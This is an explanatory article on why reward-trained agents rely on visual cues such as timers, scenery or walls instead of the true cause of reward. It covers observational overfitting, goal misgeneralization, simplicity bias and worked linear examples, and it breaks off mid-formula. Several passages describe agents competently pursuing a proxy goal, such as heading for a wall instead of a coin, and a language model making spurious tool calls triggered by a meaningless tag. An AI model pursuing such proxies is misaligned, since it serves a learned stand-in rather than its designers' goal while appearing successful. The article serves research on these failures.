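# Why reward-trained agents learn easy visual correlates of reward instead of its cause

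## How an agent trained by reward comes to rely on what it sees

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning that trains a program to act using a numerical score instead of examples of the right action. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. A program that acts from images can come to rely on something that goes along with a high score in training but does not produce it, such as a timer in the corner or a patch of scenery. Its training scores can still look perfect, and the problem appears only when that feature changes. Researchers study this problem under several names, including observational overfitting, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization (in which the program stays competent but pursues the wrong goal).

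### Agent, reward and return

Suppose a runner in a simple side-scrolling game starts at the left end of a strip of ground and can step left, step right or jump. The ground has pits in it, and a coin lies at the right end, in front of a wall. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the round, and nothing else earns points. Painted scenery scrolls past behind the runner, and a clock in the top corner counts the seconds. The designers have built 200 training levels, each with its own pits and scenery.

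The agent is the program that controls the runner. At each time step it receives an observation, which in this game is the screen image, and picks an action. It then receives a reward (1 for touching the coin, 0 otherwise) and the next image. The return is the sum of the rewards over a round, usually discounted so that a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a coin reached after 80 steps adds about 0.45 to the return, and a coin reached after 100 steps adds about 0.37. Taking longer therefore lowers the return, even though the game has no rule against it.

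A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments it is a neural network with many adjustable weights, which takes an image and outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.7 for jumping, 0.2 for stepping right and 0.1 for stepping left. A value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. In the coin game, the value is low at the start of a level full of pits and close to 1 when the runner stands next to the coin. Murphy (2024) defines these terms in *Reinforcement Learning* and also allows for observations that may hide part of the true state, a complication the coin game mostly avoids.

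### How reward changes the policy

Policy gradient methods, the family behind most of the experiments on this problem, let the agent try things and then make the actions that turned out better than expected more probable. One formula holds the idea:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights, and J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with those weights. The symbol ∇ means a list of derivatives, one per weight, each giving the effect of a small change in that weight. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. E is an average over the situations and actions that occur while the agent follows its current policy, with later steps weighted less because of the discount. Training repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction of ∇J.

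The remaining term, A(s, a), is the advantage. It is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, minus the value of s, which is the return the agent would get on average from there. Suppose the runner stands at the edge of a pit and the policy jumps half the time. Jumping leads to an average return of 0.6, and stepping forward leads into the pit and a return of 0. The value of the situation is then 0.3, so jumping has an advantage of +0.3 and stepping forward has −0.3. Both advantages change the policy so that it jumps more often.

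Subtracting the value doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to one. Murphy explains that the value is subtracted to make the estimate less noisy. Noise matters because the agent never knows the true advantage and has to estimate it from the rounds it has played.

The advantage is a single number for the whole situation. The image at the edge of the pit contains the pit, a painted tower above it and a clock that reads 12. No term in the formula identifies the pit as the reason to jump, so when the jump goes well, the update raises the probability of jumping in response to the entire image, through whichever weights affect that probability.

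### From pixels to features

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels reaches the network as 12,288 numbers, arranged in one grid each for red, green and blue. The first layers are usually convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and give a strong output wherever the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger arrangements, such as a dark gap between two stretches of ground. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into a recognition step, which reduces the image to a short list of features, and a decision step, which picks an action from that list. Engineers commonly train both steps together from the same reward.

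The filters start out random. Suppose one responds faintly to the tower, and its output happens to nudge the network towards jumping. Each successful jump under the tower then strengthens that path. The same happens to a filter that responds faintly to the pit. So the network builds its features from whatever small responses it already has, without first learning to identify the objects in the game.

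### Cause, correlate and distractor

In the coin game, touching the coin causes the reward. A correlate, or cue, is a visible feature that accompanies reward in training without producing it, such as the wall behind the coin. We can tell the two apart by changing each one, since the reward moves when the coin is moved, but touching the coin is still rewarded when the wall is removed.

A distractor has no link to reward. An example is a bird that crosses the sky at random moments, different in every round. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) applies it to any object in its mazes that does not affect reward, which could include a correlate. Designers can also turn a distractor into a cue by accident. If they give the bird a fixed timetable within each level, the agent can use the bird's position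 to tell how far through the level it is.

Correlates come in two kinds. The first is level-specific, meaning that its link to the right action changes from level to level. Jumping at the painted tower works in level 7, where the tower stands above a pit, but not in level 31, where it stands above flat ground. The clock is also level-specific, because a runner at full speed reaches the first pit at 12 seconds in level 7 and at 9 seconds in level 31. An agent can still benefit from such cues by memorizing them, since the scenery shows which level it is in. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog relied heavily on the on-screen timer, and then built the experiments in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* on this kind of cue.

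A shared cue has the same link to reward in every training level. The wall is an obvious example, because the coin is in front of it in all 200 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) sets up the game CoinRun this way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Adding levels should make memorized towers and clock readings less and less useful, but the wall would predict the coin's location just as well in 200,000 levels of this design as in 200.

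The same object can supply one cue that works only in a single level and another that works across levels. A particular painting is specific to one level, but the scenery slides backwards in every level as the runner moves forwards. Song and colleagues suggest that this motion is a likely reason why background objects mattered to their Sonic agent. Similarly, a clock reading of 12 means "jump" only in level 7, but a later time means the coin is nearer in nearly every level.

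### Why equal return leaves the feature open

In the coin game, one trained policy might head for the coin and another for the right-hand wall. In all 200 training levels, both take the same actions on the same images, so they earn the same return. J(θ) is therefore equal for both, and the policy gradient does not favor either. The policies would act differently if the coin were on a ledge halfway along the level, but no training level places it there.

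Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that if an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. The essay concerns policy gradient methods that learn without a model of the world, the same kind as in the formula above.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem using the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal. In the paper's terms, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, however long training lasts.

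An agent can also rely partly on the coin and partly on the wall. Song and colleagues give a small linear example in which the observation contains the system's state twice, once in a coding that stays fixed across levels and once in a coding specific to each level. On a single level, a controller can take a share α of its action from the fixed coding and 1 − α from the level-specific one. The total action is the same for any α, so there is a continuum of equally good solutions on that level, but only α = 1 is optimal across all possible levels.

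Hüyük and colleagues tested something very close to the clock with real pixels, using the Atari game Pong. They made the game fully deterministic, added a progress bar that counted frames, and trained agents that could see only parts of the screen. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, on a scale up to 1. An agent that saw only the counter had a training regret of 0.023, and one that saw only the playing field had 0.006, so both had nearly solved the game. Then they let a random number of idle moves pass at the start without advancing the counter. The counter-only agent's regret rose to 0.954, while the field-only agent's was 0.001.

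Masks determined what those two agents could use, so the comparison proves that both solutions exist but doesn't show which one a network would learn if both were available. Another agent in the same experiment saw the whole screen, including the playing field, the counter and some decorative images. Its regret after the idle moves was 0.655, and hiding only the counter during training reduced this to 0.001. The network had therefore used the counter in its decisions when it was visible, although the playing field contained everything it needed.

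The same gap in the reward also occurs outside video games. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model that could search the web or run code, rewarding only its final answer. During training, every factual question, the kind that benefits from search, carried a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label. When the researchers later put the tag on school mathematics problems, the share of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it). Because needless searches had not lowered the reward, training had not discouraged them.

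### What chooses instead

If two policies earn the same return, something else must determine which one the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) name two possible factors: the model's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others, and random effects such as the initial weights.

Chance plays a part in which feature an agent comes to rely on. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well. The researchers trace this to the three colour grids.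 Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid and earn the same reward. This explains much of the variation, but not all of it. In a follow-up on black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line explained a little over half of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

Chance can't explain all of these preferences, though. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and most with two in succession, and then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects. Nothing in training fixed what an agent should do with an unfamiliar pair, yet a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally had more influence than colour. Most of Ramanauskas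 and Şimşek's agents, by contrast, had preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that colour had more influence there. These regularities evidently depend on details of the images and the training. For the coin game, it is not yet known which facts about the levels, the network and the training run would let someone predict whether the agent will learn to pursue the coin or the wall.

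## Cues that hold only in the training levels

An agent that has memorized level-specific cues, such as the painted towers in the coin game, does well on its training levels and badly on new ones. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. The agent relies on parts of the observation that vary from level to level but don't affect how actions change the state of the game.

A poor score on a new level can have other causes, such as a pit wider than any the agent has practised on. To rule these out, the researchers keep the game itself the same in every level and change only how it looks.

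### An observation in two parts

Let s be the state of the game, such as the positions of the runner, the pits and the coin. In level θ the agent sees

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

The function f draws the state the same way in every level. In the coin game, it would draw the runner, the pits and the coin. The function g_θ would draw the scenery and the clock, which also depend on the state, but in a way that changes with the level. The function h combines the outputs of f and g_θ into one image.

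The part of the observation that changes between levels, g_θ(s), depends on the state, so it isn't noise. Within a single level it can contain all the information the agent needs, and a network can learn to decode it. In the next level the same state produces a different g_θ(s), so what the network learned is useless there. Earlier benchmarks also used changing backgrounds, but Song and colleagues point out that those backgrounds were only loosely linked to progress in the game, or not linked at all.

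A policy that ignores g_θ acts the same way in every level and earns the same return everywhere, so its generalization gap is zero. Any gap must therefore come from the policy's responses to g_θ. This gives a concrete meaning to a general bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap after training on m levels is at most

Rad_m + O( √( log(1/δ) / m ) )

The first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the returns of the available policies can match plus and minus signs assigned to the levels at random. If every available policy ignores g_θ, none can match such a pattern, and the term is zero. Halving the second term takes four times as many levels.

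A policy can overfit in this way to different degrees. Hüyük and colleagues call a policy over-specific if it extracts the true state along with some irrelevant features, as when an agent watches both the pits and the towers. They call it under-specific if it never extracts the true state and depends on features that don't carry over, as when an agent relies on the clock alone.

Researchers differ on what kind of generalization this involves. Song and colleagues treat each level as a separate decision problem, drawn at random from a large family. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the distinction is unnecessary, because levels with the same rules are all parts of one decision problem. A new level then just contains situations the agent hasn't seen, as a new photograph does for an image classifier. On either view,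 adding levels gives the network more data from which to learn that towers don't matter.

### The Sonic experiment

The construction is a simplified model of the Sonic agent's reliance on the on-screen timer. The Sonic agents trained on 47 levels, with reward for moving to the right, until they earned a reward of 5,000. They were then tested on 11 unseen levels, from several starting positions. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

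A saliency map shows which regions a network responds to, but not whether those responses affect its score. Song and colleagues therefore trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached a score of 5,000. A Sonic level unfolds the same way each time, so an agent can choose memorized moves from the scoreboard's timer alone.

When agents trained with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations.

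Hiding information in training thus improved play on new levels, but only by around 10%, and the test rewards were still far below 5,000. The test rewards are not quite comparable with that figure, because the test rounds began at various points in the levels. Even so, the timer probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. The scenery was still visible, and the new levels also had new layouts. This experiment can't separate the effects of scenery and layout.

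### A calculation with one step

In a simple enough problem, one can calculate exactly how much a trained policy relies on each part of the observation. Suppose a ball lies at a distance s from the centre of a line, and the agent gets one push, a, to bring it back. The ball ends up at s + a, and the agent's penalty is half the square of the ball's final distance from the centre, so the best push is −s.

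A dial, representing f(s), shows s in every level. Beside it is a large panel of gauges, representing g_θ(s). Each level connects a different gauge to the ball, and the others read zero. The policy is linear. It weights the dial's reading by w and gauge i's reading by v_i, then pushes the ball back by the weighted sum of all the readings. In level i, both the dial and gauge i read s, so the ball ends up at (1 − w − v_i)s. As with the shares α and 1 − α earlier, any weights with w + v_i = 1 are perfect in training, but only w = 1 works in every level.

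Gradient descent (the standard way to train a network, by repeated small steps that lower the cost) chooses among these solutions. Let all weights start at zero. In level i the ball falls short of the centre, and the update raises w and v_i by the same amount, because the two readings were equal. It doesn't change the weights of the other gauges, which read zero. A pass through all m levels therefore raises w m times and each v_i once. So w stays m times as large as v_i until the two add up to 1, where the error disappears and learning stops:

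w = m/(m+1),  v_i = 1/(m+1)

With one training level, the policy relies equally on the dial and the gauge. With four levels, it relies 80% on the dial and 20% on the gauge. Training longer does not change these proportions, because there is no error left to correct.

Song and colleagues solve the general case, using their linear example with two codings of the state. The state is a list of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its fixed coding, W_c s, also has n numbers, and its level-specific coding, W_θ s, has p. The matrices W_c and W_θ only rotate the state, without stretching it. The levels' codings don't overlap, which limits m to p/n. Gradient descent from zero again puts a weight of m/(m+1) on the fixed coding and 1/(m+1) on each level's own coding, and the expected cost on a new level is

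E₁ = n / (2(m+1)²) · (1 + nm/p)

The first factor comes from losing a cue that supplied 1/(m+1) of the push in the training levels. The bracket adds a smaller error because a new level's coding partly overlaps with the old ones by chance, so the weights left on those add a random push.

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, a policy that does nothing has a cost of 5. The expected cost on a new level is about 1.26 after training on one level and about 0.055 after training on nine. It falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of levels, m, which is much faster than the 1/√m rate in the general bound. Song and colleagues note that their proof depends on how many directions the training data cover, whereas the usual argument depends on averages converging as the sample grows.

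### What random initial weights leave behind

Neural networks usually start from random weights, which adds a second error. Suppose the weight on a gauge starts at 0.3 and no training level connects that gauge. The gauge reads zero throughout training, so no update changes its weight. When a new level connects the gauge, the push is wrong by 0.3s.

The weights that training does change also depend on their initial values. With a single level, only the sum w + v_1 affects the loss. If w starts at 0.2 and v_1 at −0.2, both rise by 0.5, to 0.7 and 0.3, so the initial difference between them remains.

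In general, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that occur in the training observations. In the example with n = 10 and p = 1,000, each level contributes 10 directions out of 1,010, so nine levels cover 90. Whatever the initial weights contain in the other 920 stays there. If each initial weight has standard deviation ψ, the expected extra cost is

E₂ = (ψ²n²/2) · [ (m+2)/(m+1) − (m²/(m+1)) · (n/p) ]

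With ψ = 1 this would be about 75 after one level and 51 after nine, far worse than doing nothing. The last column uses a common choice for the variance ψ², about one over the number of inputs, which here is 1/1,010.

| Training levels | Weight on the fixed coding | Weight on each level's own coding | Test cost from zero weights | Extra cost from random initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.074 |
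| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The extra loss hardly falls over the first few levels. It becomes small only when the number of levels approaches p/n (100 here), because the levels then cover nearly all the forms a cue can take. After nine levels, the two kinds of error are already about equal.

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, has a comparable result. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) gives a method for finding and discarding misleading features. The method needs about d/k + 1 training environments, where d is the number of dimensions in which those features vary and k is the number of classes, so the number of environments has to increase with the number of ways the cue can vary.

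### How far the calculation carries over

The one-step problem leaves out much of what makes the coin game hard. The dial and the gauges have fixed, separate places in the input, which Song and colleagues call a static concatenation, so an engineer could solve the problem by penalizing the weights on the gauges. In a game, pits and towers move across the same pixels, and the same filters process both. The calculation also uses exact gradients of a known cost function, whereas a reward-trained agent estimates its gradient from noisy rounds. A linear policy can't build new features such as "pit" out of pixels. With only one step, the agent's actions never affect what it sees next.

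The researchers tested some of these complications. When the linear controller acts over many steps (a standard control problem called the linear quadratic regulator), the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions. The one-step cost from zero weights barely depends on that number. They suggest that the many-step cost has a more complicated shape, which leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

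They also trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, with ten training levels, 30 invariant inputs and 100 level-specific ones. Training clearly improved test performance on CartPole (balancing a pole) and Swimmer (propelling a jointed body), but not on some other tasks. Test performance therefore depends on the underlying task, even when the cues have the same form, and on the network's depth and width. The formula m/(m+1) is best used to explain why more levels help, not to predict how much a game-playing network will rely on the scenery.

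### How many levels agents have needed

In the latest measurements, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026, *Stack more levels*) trained Super Mario Bros. agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method, and counted a level as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. An agent rewarded only for progress and winning won 9.1% of the new levels after training on 100, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. An agent also rewarded for coins and power-ups was still improving, from 75.1% after 10,000 levels to 85.5% after 50,000.

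A third agent, which got extra reward for killing enemies, had its highest win rate, 82.3%, with 10,000 training levels and dropped to 68.0% with 50,000. Every agent was trained for the same total time, so agents with more levels visited each level less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting may need more practice per level than running does. The levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so the win rates reflect both the loss of false cues and practice on more kinds of obstacle.

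The number of levels also matters less than what varies between them, because a level helps only if it varies something that the others hold constant. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment that varied either the number of scenes containing one object or the number of objects, each in one scene. Adding scenes helped most with new scenes, and adding objects helped most with new objects.

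A fixed set of levels is sometimes enough for agents to generalize. *Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzles, found that agents' gains from reinforcement learning on fixed layouts carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules, and that the gap between fixed and unseen layouts didn't grow with training. It concluded that these agents needed more variety in rules but not in levels. This is consistent with the linear calculation, where the invariant signal gets most of the weight even with few levels if it is much stronger in the input than the level-specific signal.

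The generalization gap can mislead because it shrinks both when an agent gets better on new levels and when it gets worse on the training levels. Both happened in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), which trained robot policies on up to 50 simulated scenes. Success on unseen scenes rose substantially, while success on the training scenes fell because the computing budget was fixed. The paper therefore interprets the gap together with the success rate on unseen scenes.

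Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing an agent's returns on training and new levels with the return of an agent acting at random. In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, agents trained on 200 levels did no better than random on new levels. Longer training raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but didn't change their return on new levels, so whatever they learned was specific to the 200 training levels.

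An agent's score on new levels also depends on how it picks its actions at test time. In a mining game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they drew actions from the policy's probabilities, and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. Two studies of the same agents could therefore report very different gaps between training and new levels.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of appearance more cleanly, using a platform game whose dynamics and rewards stay fixed while the rendering changes. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8%. When the backgrounds were pictures, agents trained on one picture lost 9.6% on a new one, and agents trained on three lost nothing.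 These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score from any point in training.

A plain black background gives no information about when to jump, so the agents can't have used it as a cue. The failure looks more like error from the random initial weights, since training never settled how the network should respond to other colours. The unfamiliar colours also did more than deprive the agents of information, because the agents did worse than they would have without seeing the screen. Holding down the right and jump buttons without looking succeeds 59% of the time in this game, while a loss of 98.9% leaves a success rate of about 1% at most.

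Three backgrounds were enough, whereas Mario agents needed thousands of levels, presumably because so little besides the background changed. Older results from games where everything varies at once are closer to those from Mario. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels in each of 16 games and found that closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the return on the training levels. The researchers suggest that easy levels teach skills that help with hard ones, provided the agent learns something that carries over.

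They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but what they had learned was almost no use when the sequence was random. Two years earlier, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) had found that CoinRun agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. Their best agents trained on a new level in every round, about two million in all.

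No single number of training levels is enough for every game. The number of levels helps predict how much an agent will rely on level-specific cues when the levels vary in the relevant way and the agent gets enough practice on each.

### Why more levels cannot remove a shared cue

More levels weaken a private gauge because only one level's updates raise its weight. We can add a second dial that also reads s in every training level, but only because its wiring happens to follow the ball there. This dial represents a shared cue, such as the wall behind the coin. Every level raises both dials' weights equally, so with m levels and all weights starting at zero, each dial ends at m/(2m+1) and each gauge at 1/(2m+1). With nine levels, each dial's weight is about 0.47 and each gauge's is about 0.05. With a million levels, the gauges have almost no weight, and each dial supplies about half the push.

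If the second dial then stops working, the ball stops about halfway to the centre. With n = 10, the cost can't fall below 1.25 no matter how many levels the agent has trained on. That is almost the same as the cost after training on a single level without a shared cue.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, with a theoretical result in supervised learning. It defines a measure of how differently the training environments disturb the misleading correlations. When this measure is zero, the features with a stable link to the right answer can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. The paper also predicts that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

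Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) study reinforcement learning environments that share hidden states and dynamics but differ in their observations. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, they prove that for certain classes of these environments, a method can, with high probability, recover the features that cause the return by looking for predictions that hold in every environment. But a cue shared by all the training environments also predicts the return in each of them, so comparing those environments gives no reason to reject it.

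Testing an agent on new levels doesn't reveal that it relies on a cue if those levels come from the same generator as the training levels and the cue holds in all of them. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just heads right can have a generalization gap of zero, meaning it does as well on new levels as on training levels. Even two million such levels contain no conflicting examples, in which heading right and going to the coin require different actions.

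The two dials contributed equally to the push only because their readings were equally large. If the second dial's readings were twice as large, its weight would grow twice as fast and each unit of weight would have twice the effect, so it would contribute four times as much as the first. Adding more levels would not change that ratio.

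## Simplicity bias and the several meanings of simple

The two dials in the last calculation were equally easy to use because a network could read either one with a single weight. But to act on a coin or a wall, a network has to build a detector out of pixels, and one detector may be far more complicated than the other. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions when complex ones fit as well or better. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from supervised learning, and researchers mean several different things by "simple".

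### Four measures that disagree

Suppose the painted tower in the coin game has 64 windows in an eight-by-eight grid, each lit or dark, and the right moment to jump depends on which ones are lit. Here are four possible rules.

| Jump if... | Description | How readily the answer flips | Linear pieces | Input directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top left window is lit | short | only with that window | 1 | 1 |
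| the number of lit windows is even | short | with any window | 64 | 1 |
| more than half the windows match a fixed random pattern | long | seldom | 1 | 1 |
| some row is completely lit | short | seldom | 8 | 8 |

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the rule in some agreed code. The even-number rule can be stated in a few words, but specifying the random pattern alone takes 64 bits, one for each window. The next column covers frequency. A low-frequency function changes gradually with its input, whereas the even-number rule reverses its answer whenever a single window changes.

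Linear pieces are the flat sections of the boundary between inputs that get different answers. To match a pattern, a network can add up the windows, each with a plus or minus sign, and make one cut in the total. If it applies the even-number rule by counting lit windows, it needs a cut between every pair of neighbouring counts. Input directions are the weighted sums that a rule depends on. The even-number rule needs one, the count, while the full-row rule needs a separate sum for each row.

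Only the top left window is simple on every measure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the notions of simplicity in the literature are not equivalent. One that it lists is that networks often learn low-frequency components first. Another, described in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), is that small networks end up depending on only a few input directions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues reported that finding in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). They wanted a rigorous definition because the field had no general account of what a "feature" is.

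With images, "frequency" has a second meaning. Low spatial frequencies are the broad, smooth areas of a picture, and high ones are edges and fine texture. A very simple function of the input can still respond to fine detail. For example, a network could detect a fine checkerboard with one weighted sum of pixels. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured how much more strongly a network's output responds to low spatial frequencies than to high ones. Smoothing the activation functions of an image network, which was meant to strengthen simplicity bias, raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. They point out that it can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

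### Networks that ignored half the image

The best-known experiments on simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces, or cuts, a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. The artificial data had 50 features, each of which was enough to determine the label. One feature needed only a single cut. The other 49 were "slab" features, on which the two classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four cuts. A network could have combined all 50 features, which would have made it much harder to fool.

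To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the one-cut feature left the networks guessing. Shuffling all the slab features at once made no difference, even with 249 of them and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Networks trained without the one-cut feature used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

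The next experiment used images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with every 0 next to a car and every 1 next to a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, trained on 50,000 of these pairs, classified them perfectly but used only the digits. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the one-cut feature could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each slab feature (now with seven bands) could classify all of them. The networks still relied entirely on the one-cut feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had evidently fitted most of the training examples that the one-cut feature misclassified, but in a way that didn't generalize to new data.

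Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and inputs made up of one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise features. With d inputs, gradient descent makes the weight on the linear feature roughly √d times the weight on the slab, and the slab's weight barely changes from its initial value. This holds even if the classes are much closer together on the linear feature than on the slab.

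The artificial data are the strongest part of this evidence because the researchers fixed the number of pieces before training. For the joined images, they did not count pieces and treated the digit as the simpler half by analogy. They hypothesized that misleading features in real data are usually simple.

### What later experiments confirm and qualify

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with a plain four-layer network. Swapping the digits 0 and 1 in the test images made the network misclassify nearly all of them, while swapping the cars and trucks had no effect. To find the network's main features, Yunis identified the directions to which each layer's weights responded most strongly, then retrained from scratch with those directions blocked, and repeated this many times. In later rounds,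 swapping the vehicles caused errors on well over half the images, but by then the blocking had destroyed much of the digit signal and the networks' ordinary accuracy had fallen. On larger image networks, the procedure produced features hardly more useful than those from ordinary retraining with new random weights.

The strength of the bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, which is commonly used to train both agents and classifiers. On artificial clusters of points, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on several datasets with misleading correlations.

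In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. They then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. The network relied more on the digit's shape when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method, and more on the pixel when trained with Muon.

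This result is hard to explain if simplicity means having few linear pieces. A classifier can read a single pixel with one weight, yet ordinary training favoured the handwriting. Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking, and Muon then did better on digits without the pixel. Brightness changes how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, a property called availability, without changing the rule's length or number of pieces. Muon also doesn't guarantee that a network learns every feature. When Yunis used it on the joined images, the network still ignored the photographs.

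In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the bias comes from the ReLU, the usual activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained networks to discover better activation functions for particular tasks. The best functions for image classification were almost the same as the ReLU, but for some other tasks, including cases of shortcut learning, functions that favoured more complex solutions worked better.

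Simplicity bias also appears in real medical images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using either ten-channel infrared images or colour images of the same tissue after staining. Test accuracy was 76.4% on the infrared images and 83.9% on the stained ones. The infrared images contained enough information for similar accuracy, because a classifier reached 83.2% on artificial stained images that a network generated from them.

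When the researchers averaged away all spatial detail and retrained the networks, the infrared networks lost less than half a percentage point, while the stained-tissue networks lost more than 20. The average infrared spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training images. Oh and colleagues suggest that this left too little pressure to learn shapes. The spectrum is a real sign of disease, so even a valid simple feature can keep a network from learning something better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks that depend on texture, where networks used a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better.

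### Simplicity as compression

These experiments do not establish how much accuracy a network will give up for a given gain in simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose measuring this tradeoff in bits.

Imagine that two people have the same N images, and one of them wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting labels and then transmit only the corrections. If p is the rule, the total cost is

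L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

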